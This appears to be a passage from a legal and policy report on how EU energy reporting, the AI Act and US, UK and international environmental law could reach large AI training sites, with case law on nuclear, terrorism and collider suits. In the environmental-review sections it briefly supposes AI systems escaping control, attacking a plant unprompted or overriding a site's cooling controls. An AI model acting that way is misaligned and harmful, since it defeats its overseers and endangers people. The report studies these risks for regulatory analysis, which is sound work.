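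Some member states already have binding PUE limits. IO+ reports that new data centers in the Netherlands must have a PUE of 1.2 or less. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 applies to data centers of 300 kilowatts or more. As passed, it requires those that opened before July 2026 to reach a PUE of 1.5 by July 2027 and 1.3 by July 2030, while newer ones must reach 1.2 within two years of opening. The maximum fine is €100,000, which the example site spends on electricity in ten hours at €100 per megawatt-hour. In 2025 Germany's governing parties agreed to cut the Act back to what EU law requires. Because EU law sets no PUE limits, this could remove the German limits.

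Limits on PUE could even increase training. A site that draws 100 MW with a PUE of 1.5 has about 67 MW left for its computers. If the operator lowers the PUE to 1.2, the computers can use about 83 MW, so the same grid connection supports 25% more computing.

The EU is also trying to make data centers quicker to build. In April 2025, the Commission announced the Cloud and AI Development Act as part of a plan to at least triple EU data center capacity within five to seven years. The Commission suggested simpler permits for projects that use resources efficiently. In *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), Linklaters expects sustainability assessments under the Act to use the new label. If the Act works this way, a project with a poor grade could miss out on a faster permit, but the developer could still apply in the ordinary way.

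Critics dispute the need for more capacity. SOMO's *EU’s data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power* cites research by the think tank Leitmotiv, which found that Dutch data centers use only about a third of the grid capacity they have reserved.

The separate regulation on faster environmental assessments is further along. The Irish Times' *New EU law to speed up construction of data centres* (2026) reports that Parliament backed it on 26 November by 376 votes to 268 and will next negotiate with the Council. Authorities could presume that a data center serves an "overriding public interest", and a project might get tacit approval if they miss a deadline. An authority that wanted to examine a training site closely would then have to do so before the deadline.

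### The secrecy clause

Article 12 requires operators to publish their figures, except for trade secrets, but the 2024 regulation requires the Commission and the member states to keep everything they receive about an individual site confidential. The public gets only totals and averages for each country and for the EU. Even if the example run had taken place in the EU in 2025, it would have added only about 1% to the reported total, and nobody could have picked it out.

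Schmidt and Joyner's *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (2026) traces the confidentiality clause to Microsoft and to DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* says the Commission copied the binding clause and a passage in the preamble from Microsoft's and DigitalEurope's proposals. Computing's *EU bowed to Big Tech lobbying to keep datacentre impact secret* describes a leaked email in which a senior Commission official told national authorities to keep the data confidential.

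Few operators publish the figures themselves. According to TechRadar's *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water*, only 44 of the 186 Dutch sites had public electricity figures and 47 had public water figures. The count comes from *Data Centre Silence* (2026), an investigation by the Dutch nonprofit Lighthouse Reports, which also requested the data in all 27 member states and received many refusals.

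Lighthouse Reports has complained to the committee that oversees compliance with the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. The committee was due to consider in November whether to admit the complaint. Nicolás González Casares, a Spanish Social Democrat, is among the members of the European Parliament who oppose the clause. At the committee meeting on 10 November, he called for consumption figures for every site.

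Companies say that the clause protects their commercial interests. This is partly valid, since a rival could use a site's exact consumption to estimate its spare computing capacity. But outsiders such as Epoch AI already estimate the power of the largest sites from satellite images and permit files. The secrecy probably matters more to people living near smaller sites, which nobody monitors by satellite.

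### What an annual total hides

Even if the clause were removed and every report became public, the example site's annual total wouldn't show whether it included the 216 GWh run. Readers could rule out a site as the host of the whole run only if it reported less than 216 GWh. If the run lasted from January to March 2026, the operator would not have to report that year's total until 15 May 2027, more than 13 months after training ended.

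The other indicators add little. Operators report server capacity using a benchmark meant for general-purpose machines, which measures AI chips poorly. Each data center on a shared campus reports separately, so a training run that used three of them would be split across three reports. A landlord may collect its tenants' figures through "an anonymous internal reporting mechanism", so even its own records may not link the electricity to a developer.

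Data traffic could provide a weak clue, because a site that serves users constantly exchanges data with them, while a training run mostly communicates internally. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), the main text of the March draft, removes the traffic indicators because they aren't needed for the label and some companies found them hard to report. It also replaces the municipality with a much larger statistical region.

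To identify a training run, a regulator would need the site's electricity use by the hour or finer, the name of the company using the machines, and the model it was training. The electricity data should be the easiest to get. German grid operators, for example, already record the load of large electricity users every 15 minutes. But meter data can show at most that a site is probably training something, so the regulator would have to ask the data center operator for the customer's name and then ask the customer which model it was training.

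### Detecting training from power use

In a large training run, thousands of GPUs calculate at the same time, exchange results, and then calculate again, so their power use rises and falls together. In inference, each group of chips handles requests from different users, so the small ups and downs mostly cancel out and total power use follows user demand over the day.

Patel and colleagues, in *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (2024), measured the power use of training and inference clusters at Microsoft. A training cluster's power use could change by more than a third of its provisioned power within two seconds, compared with about 9% for an inference cluster. Training also came closer to using all of the available power. A meter read every second could therefore distinguish the two quite well, at least if one job filled the site. Hourly readings would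 miss the swings, but they could show a steady load that lasted for weeks and didn't drop at night.

Sensors inside the machines give much better data. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), Tang and colleagues published records of power, temperature and memory use from thousands of jobs on a university cluster. Simple programs could identify the type of model from these records in around nine cases out of ten. However, the researchers had a sensor on every chip and examples of each type to learn from, and a regulator outside the building would have neither.

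Operators are also removing the signal for reasons other than secrecy, since the swings in power use can damage generators and destabilize the grid. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes several ways to smooth out the swings. Chips can run useless calculations while they wait for data, their power controls can limit how fast consumption changes, or batteries can absorb the difference. A grid meter outside a site with enough batteries would show almost constant power use.

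Steady power use doesn't prove that a data center is training AI, because operators can run non-urgent inference jobs at night, when user demand is low. Training also increasingly includes a stage called reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and learns from their scores. Generating those answers is inference, so the power use of this stage can look like that of a site serving users.

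*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) discusses energy monitoring as one of ten ways to check whether a country is training models in breach of a treaty. Like satellite images, it doesn't require access to the site. It seems best suited to finding large undeclared sites, which inspectors could then visit. EU regulators already know about the sites that report, and they can ask the developer directly.

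### The AI Act links energy to safety

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the clearest legal link between a training run's energy use and AI safety. It regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks, and imposes extra duties on those with "systemic risk", such as the risk of causing a major accident or helping someone build weapons. Two of its annexes mention energy.

Annex XI lists what a provider, the company offering the model, must include in its technical documentation, such as the computing resources used for training, the training time and the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". A provider that doesn't know the energy figure may estimate it from the computing resources. Providers of freely licensed open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

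Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider when deciding whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk. One criterion is the amount of computation used for training. The Commission can measure this in calculations or infer it from other evidence, such as the estimated cost, time and energy consumption of the training. The law treats energy use as evidence of how much computation went into a model, and computation as evidence of what the model might be able to do.

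This route is unnecessary for most frontier models, because the Act presumes that a model has the capabilities in question once its training exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Energy figures could help the Commission test a provider's claim that its model is below that level. Epoch AI's assumptions about Grok 4 imply that each GPU uses about 1.28 kilowatt-hours per hour of training, including cooling, so the example run's 216 GWh would power around 170 million GPU hours. Nvidia's H100, which many developers have used, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second at a common level of precision, and training might achieve a third of that. The run would then total about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, twenty times the threshold, and would pass the threshold on the fifth day, after using about 11 GWh.

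Energy use gives only a rough estimate of training computation. Training GPT-4 used about 42 GWh for an estimated 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, about twice as much energy as the same computation would take on newer chips. An energy figure is far more informative if the regulator also knows the type of chip, which is probably why the annex refers to a combination of variables.

#### Who can demand the figures

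The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can demand the documentation, and national authorities responsible for the AI Act can ask for it too. Providers that signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, use a standard form with a field for training energy in megawatt-hours. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to document their models' energy use.

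Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules or withholding information. The Act gives the public no right to see the documents and requires the authorities to protect trade secrets. The environmental agency that issued a site's permits has no special access either.

Article 12 covers sites in the EU, but most of the largest AI data centers are in the United States. The AI Act, however, applies to any provider that offers a model in the EU, wherever the training took place. If OpenAI trains a model in Texas and sells access to it in France, the AI Office can ask how much energy the training used, although no European authority has power over the Texas site.

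The documents usually arrive too late to affect the training. A provider must have them ready when it puts the model on the EU market, so the duty doesn't cover models kept for internal research. The provider must notify the Commission earlier, within two weeks of a model crossing the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold or of learning that it will. According to the preamble, developers can know this before the training ends because they plan their computing in advance. The Commission can later require a provider to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model, but the Act gives it no express power to stop a training run.

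The Commission could in principle compare its two sets of figures. If a provider reported that a model took 20 GWh to train at an EU site, and that site's consumption had jumped by 200 GWh in the same year, the AI Office would have a reason to ask questions. But Annex XI doesn't require providers to report where the training took place, and the site might have used the extra power for something else. An official who used the energy database this way might also face a claim of misuse of powers, since the Commission collects those data to improve energy efficiency.

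### Proposals for stronger rules

Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina in Germany, has argued for several years that the EU should regulate AI's environmental effects more directly. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), which he wrote with Ebert, Alder and Herbrich, makes twelve proposals. It argues for interpreting the AI Act's reporting duties to include inference, since a popular model can use more energy answering users than it did in training. It recommends measuring energy at the servers, so that the figure reflects the AI work and not the building's cooling. It also calls for binding efficiency and renewable energy targets for data centers, and for providers to consider environmental harm when they assess a model's risks.

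Measuring at the servers would be the most useful of these for a safety regulator, because a developer that metered the machines used in a training run could report the run's energy without guessing its share of the site's total. Linklaters reports that the July version of the rating scheme requires operators to measure their computers' energy at each rack, though they would still report only the annual total.

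In *Sustainable AI Regulation* (2024), Hacker suggests going beyond reporting by limiting training data, capping energy consumption and bringing AI into the EU's Emissions Trading System, in which companies must buy allowances for the carbon dioxide they emit. The trading system would hardly slow a frontier developer. If gas plants supplied the example run and emitted 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the run would cause about 86,000 tonnes of emissions. The allowances would cost about €7 million at €80 a tonne, compared with roughly $340 million to rent 170 million GPU hours at $2 each. European power plants above 20 MW already buy allowances and pass the cost on, so the developer might be paying for them anyway.

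A fixed cap would have a larger effect. If a law limited each training run to 100 GWh, the example run could not take place in the EU at its present size, however clean its electricity or efficient its cooling. The authorities could enforce the cap only if they knew each run's energy use while it was under way, and no EU law now requires such reporting. A cap in gigawatt-hours would also loosen over time, because each new generation of chips does more calculations with the same energy.

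## Can environmental review weigh the dangers of the AI model itself?

If an environmental assessment could lawfully cover what a trained model might do, an authority worried about AI safety could say so openly. It might want to study misuse, such as someone using the model to attack computer systems, and loss of control, where an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't stop it. An assessment of a private data center almost certainly can't cover either risk under current American law, and probably can't in Europe. American judges have heard similar arguments about nuclear war, terrorism and the destruction of the Earth.

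### The link courts require

The leading American case followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. One of the plant's two reactors was damaged while the other was shut down for refueling. When the owner wanted to restart the undamaged reactor, a group of local residents argued that NEPA required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, to study the anxiety and stress the restart would cause. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983).

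Justice Rehnquist wrote that NEPA covers effects on the physical environment. Harm to people counts only if it has a "reasonably close causal relationship" to a physical change. He compared this to the rule in injury law that people are liable only for the fairly direct results of their actions. Restarting the reactor would release warm water and a little radiation, and the NRC had studied both. The residents' stress came from the risk of another accident, and he reasoned that a risk is by definition something that hasn't happened in the physical world.

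The severity of a harm does not affect whether NEPA covers it. Rehnquist imagined federal rules so strict that they forced hospitals to close. Many patients might die, but their deaths would not be environmental effects. By the same reasoning, NEPA would not cover deaths from a cyberattack that shut down hospital computers.

Under the opinion, an assessment can still cover a disaster that may never happen, provided it would damage the physical environment. In a footnote, Rehnquist treated the effects of an actual accident separately, and the NRC had studied those effects. He also quoted Senator Henry Jackson, one of NEPA's sponsors, who said the government did not intend to take actions that "endanger the continued existence or the health of mankind". Rehnquist used the line to show that Jackson had air, land and water in mind, though it might appeal to an AI safety group.

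An agency also doesn't have to study harm it has no power to prevent. In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency writing safety rules for Mexican trucks didn't have to study the environmental effects of the extra traffic, because it had no authority to keep the trucks out of the country. Congress added in 2023 that impact statements must cover "reasonably foreseeable" environmental effects, and since *Seven County*, judges have had to defer to an agency's reasonable choice about how far to trace those effects.

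The Army Corps of Engineers, which issues wetland permits, has unusually broad discretion because it must decide whether a project is in the public interest, and its regulations list safety among the factors. An AI safety group could argue that the Corps may refuse a permit because of the model a site would train. But courts have read the Corps's role narrowly. In 2014 a federal appeals court let it approve the filling of streams for a Kentucky coal mine without studying how the mine as a whole would affect people's health. Harm from an AI model would be linked to a data center's wetland permit much less directly than the neighbors' health was to the mine's permit.

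State laws cover more data centers than NEPA does, but they have similar limits. California's law defines the environment as the physical conditions in the area a project affects, and an agency that investigates an effect and finds it too speculative can say so and end its analysis of that effect. New York's definition is broader and includes neighborhood character, so officials there may have to consider whether a building will push out poorer residents. Even so, the harm must result from activity at the site and affect people nearby.

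### Nuclear war and terrorism

In the 1980s the US Air Force planned a network of 300-foot radio towers that could carry orders to its nuclear forces during and after a nuclear war. Opponents in Oregon and California argued that the towers would make war more likely and turn nearby areas into targets. They wanted the Air Force to study the environmental effects of a nuclear war before building. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against them in *No Gwen Alliance of Lane County v. Aldridge* (1988).

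The Air Force argued that courts shouldn't hear the case because it concerned defense policy. The judges disagreed, since the opponents were asking for a study, not a ruling on whether the towers were wise. But they held that the link between the towers and a war was "too attenuated". The opponents had admitted that their claim about the probability of war was speculative. The judges also thought a detailed account of a nuclear war's effects would be useless because everyone already knows the effects would be catastrophic.

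These reasons apply only partly to AI. An AI safety group wouldn't have to make the same admission, and it could offer evidence, such as tests of what a developer's earlier models could do. The consequences of losing control of an AI system are also not common knowledge, so a study might tell officials something new. However, experts disagree widely about that danger, and an agency could cite the disagreement as proof that any study would be guesswork.

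After the attacks of September 11, 2001, opponents of nuclear plants asked the NRC to study the risk of terrorism. Pacific Gas and Electric wanted to store used nuclear fuel at its Diablo Canyon plant in California, and a local group argued that the storage site would attract an attack. The NRC refused to consider this, saying that the possibility of an attack was too far removed from its licensing decision and that the probability was impossible to measure.

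In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), the Ninth Circuit ruled against the NRC in a dispute over terrorism. The judges divided the chain of causes into a government decision, a change in the physical environment, and an effect on people. They read the Three Mile Island case as about the link between the physical change and the effect on people. The terrorism dispute was about whether the decision might lead to the physical change, and for that link they asked only whether an attack was "remote and highly speculative". The NRC was reviewing its security from top to bottom against this threat, which made it hard to call an attack remote. The judges added that an agency can study an unlikely disaster without quantifying its probability.

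The 2006 opinion is the most helpful American ruling for anyone who wants officials to study a rare catastrophe, but it achieved little at Diablo Canyon. The NRC wrote a supplementary assessment and again decided that it didn't need a full impact statement. The local group challenged that decision too, and lost in the Ninth Circuit in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011). The 2006 opinion also quoted a federal regulation that required agencies to consider low-probability catastrophes if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis, but the White House office that issued the regulation withdrew it in 2025.

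New Jersey made a similar argument when it asked the NRC to study a possible aircraft attack on the Oyster Creek nuclear plant before renewing the plant's license for 20 years. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, rejected the argument in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009). The judges pointed out that such an attack could happen only if a criminal carried it out and the agencies that guard the skies failed to stop it. The NRC controls what happens inside a plant and has no authority over the airspace above.

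The judges then cited rulings that fertilizer makers were not responsible when bombers used their products at the World Trade Center in 1993 and in Oklahoma City in 1995. They also cited a case in which a court let an agency ignore the possibility that a "deranged criminal" would tamper with bottles. Misuse of an AI model closely resembles these cases, since a criminal would be using a lawful product in a way its maker didn't intend. The comparison is weaker if the developer knew that its model was unusually good at attacking computers. Under the injury-law principles the Third Circuit cited, people may be responsible for someone else's crime if they should have realized they were creating a likely opportunity for it.

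Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) noted after the New Jersey ruling that the two appeals courts now disagreed. The Supreme Court has never settled the question, but the deference it required in *Seven County* makes the New Jersey approach more likely to prevail.

Even the more generous California ruling would give an AI safety group little help. In that case, the feared attacks would have struck the facility the NRC was licensing, and the radiation would have come from material the NRC had allowed there. A group that feared a bomb attack on a data center's diesel tanks would have a comparable case. The harm from a trained model, however, would happen elsewhere, after the model had left the data center.

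### Breeder reactors, engineered bacteria and a particle collider

Three other suits used environmental law to challenge a technology that the plaintiffs feared. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission was developing breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use. The Scientists' Institute for Public Information, a group of scientists, worried about the plutonium and radioactive waste that an industry of these reactors would create. The commission offered a separate study of each test plant. In *Scientists' Institute for Public Information v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that the commission also had to study the entire reactor program. *Comprehensive Planning Under NEPA*, a 1975 article in the Environmental Law Reporter, called the case the leading decision on when an agency must study a whole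 program.

Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that by the time the reactors were ready to sell, the government would have spent so much on them that it would be hard to choose anything else. Agencies therefore had to do some forecasting and couldn't dismiss all talk of future effects as crystal-ball gazing. He told courts to consider how likely the technology was to succeed and how soon, how much was already known about its effects, whether the spending was closing off alternatives, and how severe the effects would be. These four questions would also apply well to frontier AI.

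The plaintiffs won because the government was running the program itself and because plutonium and waste are physical. Private companies train frontier models, so there is usually no federal program to study. The Supreme Court also narrowed Wright's approach in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), holding that an agency must prepare an impact statement only once there is an actual proposal for action. Under that rule, the D.C. Circuit held in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Lyng* (1987) that the Agriculture Department's decision to focus research on breeding larger, faster-growing animals was not a proposal and needed no program-wide study.

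A federal program to train models would be closer to the breeder reactor program. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to train AI models for science on government computers. A plaintiff would still have to identify a definite proposal and physical effects.

The foundation in the animal case, run by Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who opposed genetic engineering, had won a better-known suit two years earlier. Scientists at the University of California had altered bacteria so that they no longer helped frost form on leaves, and wanted to spray them on potato plants. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which oversaw such research, approved the test. Rifkin feared the bacteria would spread, displace natural ones and perhaps change rainfall.

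The D.C. Circuit blocked the test in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985) because the NIH had not properly assessed whether the test needed an impact statement and had barely considered whether the bacteria might spread. The court did not find that the bacteria were dangerous, and it lifted the part of the trial judge's order that stopped the NIH from approving other releases. The Environmental Protection Agency soon took over the approval of such tests. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld one of its permits in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986), and the university sprayed its potatoes with the bacteria in 1987.

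This is the closest an American court has come to requiring environmental review of a new technology because of what the technology itself might do. The reasoning does not carry over to AI models, though an AI safety group could compare a model whose files anyone can download to a bacterium that leaves the test plot and multiplies. The bacteria, unlike a model, would have entered the soil and air directly, and the NIH was deciding whether to approve their release. No federal statute requires an agency's approval before a company trains or releases an AI model, so there is no agency decision about the model for NEPA to govern.

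The third suit concerned the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva run by the European physics organization CERN. Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner feared that it would create tiny black holes or a hypothetical form of matter that could destroy the Earth. In *Sancho v. Department of Energy* (2008), a federal judge in Hawaii dismissed their case about two weeks after the collider first ran. The United States had paid less than a tenth of the construction cost and didn't control the machine, so its contribution was not a major federal action.

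Wagner appealed and lost in 2010. The appeals judges held that a speculative fear of future harm was not an injury that entitled him to sue. They added that if the Earth were destroyed, the government's failure to write an impact statement would not be the cause.

Physicists overwhelmingly rejected the collider fears, but some leading AI researchers take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. A plaintiff in an AI case would therefore have a far stronger scientific record than the collider plaintiffs had. That advantage would be limited, because neither court in the collider case decided the scientific question.

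### Major accidents and downstream effects in Europe

The EU's EIA Directive requires an assessment to cover effects on human health as well as on nature. A 2014 amendment added the effects that could follow from the "vulnerability of the project to risks of major accidents and/or disasters" that are relevant to it. A lawyer could argue that losing control of an AI system is a major accident that threatens human health. The EU's Court of Justice generally reads the directive broadly. In *Abraham* (2008), a case about Liège airport, it held that an assessment must cover the use of the finished project as well as its construction. Some data centers are built to train models, so the ruling could support assessing the training too.

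The wording works against this argument. "Vulnerability" refers to the project's exposure to events that could then cause harm around it. The preamble to the 2014 amendment gives flooding, sea level rise and earthquakes as examples. A flood that washed diesel out of a data center's backup tanks would be a typical case.

The directive doesn't define a major accident, but it refers to Seveso III, another EU law, which covers sites that store dangerous chemicals. Seveso III defines a major accident as an event such as a fire, explosion or large emission that results from "uncontrolled developments" at a site and involves dangerous substances. Loss of control of an AI system fits the phrase "uncontrolled developments" rather well, but a model is not a dangerous substance, and most of the harm people fear from it would not come from an accident at the site.

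The Court of Justice has also required a physical link for some other kinds of harm. In *Leth* (2013), a woman living near Vienna's airport wanted compensation because its expansion had lowered the value of her house. The Court held that an assessment need only cover effects on property that, by their nature, are also likely to affect the environment. Financial losses from a cyberattack would fall outside that requirement.

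Timing is another obstacle. In 2011 the Court of Justice held that renewing Brussels Airport's operating permit was not a "project" under the directive, because it involved no works or physical changes to the site. Starting a new training run on existing machines would not be a project either.

The broadest European ruling on distant effects is *Finch v. Surrey County Council* (2024), in which the UK Supreme Court applied the British version of the same rules. The council had approved oil wells at Horse Hill, south of London. The assessment counted about 140,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases from operating the site but not the more than 10 million tonnes that would come from burning the oil. Sarah Finch, a local campaigner, argued that the burning was an effect of the project, and three of the five judges agreed.

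Lord Leggatt, writing for the majority, rejected the idea that an effect has to occur near the site, because where the oil was burned made no difference to the climate. He also considered it irrelevant that other authorities might regulate the burning, whereas the American rule lets an agency ignore what it doesn't control. An AI safety group could use both points, since a model trained in England could do harm anywhere and councils have no power over AI.

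The group would still have to meet the majority's test of causation. Everyone in *Finch* agreed that the oil would inevitably be refined and burned. Leggatt contrasted oil with products like steel, which have so many uses that nobody could say what emissions would follow from making them. He also wrote that "conjecture and speculation" have no place in an assessment. A trained model is more like steel. Most people will use it for harmless work, and the developer may never release it. *Finch* therefore mainly helps opponents of a data center challenge its electricity use, because a site that draws 100 MW from gas-fired power stations will certainly cause emissions there.

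English planning law gives some weight to public fear, even when the fear has no scientific basis. In a 1997 case about a chemical waste plant in Newport, the Court of Appeal accepted that such fear could in rare cases justify refusing permission. In the United States, residents lost a case on almost the same point after the Three Mile Island accident. Courts have not tested whether fear of an AI model could count. A council that refused a data center on this ground would have to show that people feared the use of that land rather than AI in general.

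### Who may sue, and whether their motives matter

A plaintiff in a US federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the challenged decision causes and that a ruling could remedy. A plaintiff who complains about a missing study doesn't have to prove that the study would have changed the decision, but does need a personal interest that the project threatens. The group that opposed the radio towers qualified because its members hiked, fished and watched birds where the Air Force planned to build. The Ninth Circuit also rejected the Air Force's objection that many other people would suffer the same injury. A claim about an AI disaster would therefore not fail just because the disaster threatened everyone. It would more likely fail because the threat is too uncertain, as in the collider case.

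A plaintiff can get around this problem with a more ordinary injury. In *WildEarth Guardians v. Jewell* (2013), environmental groups challenged federal coal leases in Wyoming. The D.C. Circuit held that they could not sue over climate change, because they couldn't trace a particular injury to these leases. But their members had seen and breathed pollution near the mine, which was enough to let them sue. Since canceling the leases would remedy that injury, the groups could attack any flaw in the impact statement, including its treatment of climate change. By the same logic, a neighbor who breathes a data center's exhaust could argue that the impact statement should have covered the model, but would then lose on causation.

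NEPA has no citizen-suit provision, so plaintiffs sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies. That act also requires the plaintiff's interest to be among those NEPA arguably protects. In *Ashley Creek Phosphate Co. v. Norton* (2005), a mining company challenged the impact statement for a rival's phosphate mine, and the Ninth Circuit rejected the challenge because the company's interest was purely commercial. An AI company that wanted to slow down a competitor would have the same problem, as would an artist or programmer whose only complaint was that AI would take their work.

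Once a plaintiff has a protected interest, a second motive rarely matters. The radio tower suit was about nuclear war, and the judges wrote that the towers' ordinary environmental effects were "of marginal importance to the plaintiffs", who had added a claim about them almost as an afterthought. The judges still ruled on that claim, and rejected it because the Air Force had studied those effects. In *Realty Income Trust v. Eckerd* (1977), the D.C. Circuit let a property company raise environmental harm even though its real interest was probably money.

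California goes further. In 2011, its Supreme Court let a coalition of plastic bag makers use the state's environmental review law to challenge a city's ban on plastic bags, although the coalition lost. Courts allow such suits because the judge is checking whether the authority followed the law, and the answer doesn't depend on who sued. Federal judges can, however, penalize parties or lawyers who file papers for an improper purpose, such as harassment or needless delay. An AI safety group with a sound legal claim has little to fear from that rule, but it would be unwise to announce that it was suing only to delay a training run.

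English courts may look at motive more closely. A claimant needs a "sufficient interest" in the matter, which judges usually interpret generously. In *Feakins* (2003), however, the Court of Appeal said that a claimant with no private interest could lose standing by acting from ill will or for some other improper purpose. Courts could also consider whether the claimant's real reason for suing was something other than genuine concern about the decision. This would matter for an AI safety organization that sued alone over a data center's water use, but much less if a resident joined the case. In the Iver case, the technology campaign group Foxglove sued together with an environmental charity.

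The EIA Directive gives automatic standing to groups that promote environmental protection and meet their country's conditions. A group devoted to AI safety would probably not qualify and would need an environmental partner or an affected neighbor. In 2015 the Court of Justice held that Germany couldn't stop people from raising arguments in court merely because they hadn't raised them earlier, but said countries may exclude arguments made "abusively or in bad faith".

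### Turbine smoke, a cyberattack and loss of control

Suppose the 100 MW example site burns gas for its own power and needs a federal permit to fill a wetland, so NEPA applies. Its turbines might emit hundreds of tons of nitrogen oxides a year. These emissions are a nearly certain physical change at the site, and they would harm people nearby. An impact statement that ignored them would be vulnerable in court, and any neighbor who breathed the exhaust could sue. In England or the EU, a full assessment would also have to cover them.

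Suppose a criminal uses a model trained at the site to break into a chemical plant's controls, causing a toxic leak. Because the leak is a physical change, this kind of cyberattack has the best chance of counting as an environmental effect. But the training run, the developer's decision to release the model, a crime and the failure of the plant's defenses all come between the permit and the leak, and the Corps controls none of them. If the developer could have trained the same model at another site, the permit also made no difference to the leak. The Third Circuit would readily find the link too remote. Under the Ninth Circuit's 2006 ruling, the plaintiff could at least argue that such attacks are no longer speculative, especially with evidence of earlier ones.

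If the AI system attacked the plant on its own, the developer's system would have done the harm without a human criminal intervening, so the comparison with the fertilizer bombs would be much weaker. That would help the plaintiff somewhat, but it wouldn't give the Corps any power over the model.

Loss of control on a larger scale could be far worse than any harm these courts have considered, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that the gravity of a harm doesn't make it environmental. For the harm to count, a plaintiff would have to describe a particular sequence of events that ended in damage to land, air or water, and each added step would make the account more speculative. An accident at the site itself is the exception. If a system in training overrode the cooling controls and started a fire, an assessment could treat the fire like any other.

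Legislatures could require environmental review to cover the AI models that a data center will train. Rehnquist wrote in 1983 that agencies need not study psychological harm until Congress gave them a more explicit instruction, and Congress could give such an instruction for AI models. Agencies would then need staff who understood AI, and they could still approve a site after describing the danger. A law requiring approval of the model itself, such as the prerelease review proposed in S. 4214, would address the danger more directly.

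## Does international environmental law reach a training site through its footprint?

When a data center's smoke or water use harms another country, that country's government can turn to international law. The relevant rules bind governments rather than companies, so any claim would be against the government that allowed the site. That government must study serious cross-border risks in advance and take reasonable steps to prevent them, but the neighboring country cannot veto the project.

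### The duty to prevent harm across borders

The duty goes back to a private metal smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose sulphur fumes damaged farmland in Washington state. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible. It ruled that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. The tribunal also set emission limits for the smelter that varied with the season and the weather. It had the power to do this because the two governments had agreed by treaty to let it decide.

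The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, has since broadened this into a rule of customary law, which binds all states because they generally follow it as law. A state must use all the means at its disposal to keep activities on its territory from causing significant damage to another state's environment. The standard is "due diligence", so the state must pass suitable rules, enforce them and monitor the results. A state that does all this has met the standard even if an accident still happens.

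### Informing the neighbor

The most detailed account of the procedure is in the International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). Uruguay had approved two pulp mills on its side of a river that forms its border with Argentina. Under a 1975 treaty, a country that planned large works on the river had to go through these steps:

1. It informs a joint river commission, which has 30 days to decide whether the plan might cause significant damage to the other country.

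2. If the plan might do so, or if the commission can't decide, it notifies the other country and provides an environmental impact assessment.

3. The other country has 180 days to object and suggest changes.

4. If it objects, the two countries have another 180 days to negotiate, and after that either can go to the Court.

Uruguay gave both mills their first environmental authorizations without informing the commission. Uruguay argued that the companies had told the commission about their plans, but the judges held that the government had to do so itself. By the same reasoning, a developer's announcement of a new data center would not fulfil the host government's duty.

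Building may not begin during these steps, which could delay a project by about 13 months if the neighbor used all the time allowed. Once the negotiating period ends, the country may build even if a lawsuit is pending. Argentina sued in May 2006 and asked the Court to stop construction in the meantime, but the judges refused ten weeks later. They gave their final judgment in April 2010, almost four years after Argentina sued, which is enough time for sixteen 90-day training runs. By then, one mill was already running. The judges found that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform, notify and negotiate, but that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution. They declined to order the mill's removal because the procedural breaches alone did not justify it.

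The Court also held that customary law requires an environmental impact assessment, even without a treaty, when an industrial project may do significant harm across a border. McIntyre, in *The World Court’s Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*, counts this among the judgment's main contributions to environmental law. But the judges left the contents of the assessment to each country's own law, so a country with weak rules can comply with a fairly thin one. They also found that the agreements Argentina relied on created no duty to consult the people who would be affected.

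In two joined cases, *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015) and *Construction of a Road in Costa Rica along the San Juan River* (2015), the Court clarified when the duty to assess applies. Costa Rica had built a road about 160 km long, most of it beside a river that belongs to Nicaragua, without an environmental impact assessment. Costa Rica said it was facing an emergency, but the Court disagreed and found that it had broken the law. Nicaragua did not prove significant harm, because soil washed off the road made up at most 2% of the river's sediment. The Court's only remedy for the missing assessment was to declare that Costa Rica had acted unlawfully.

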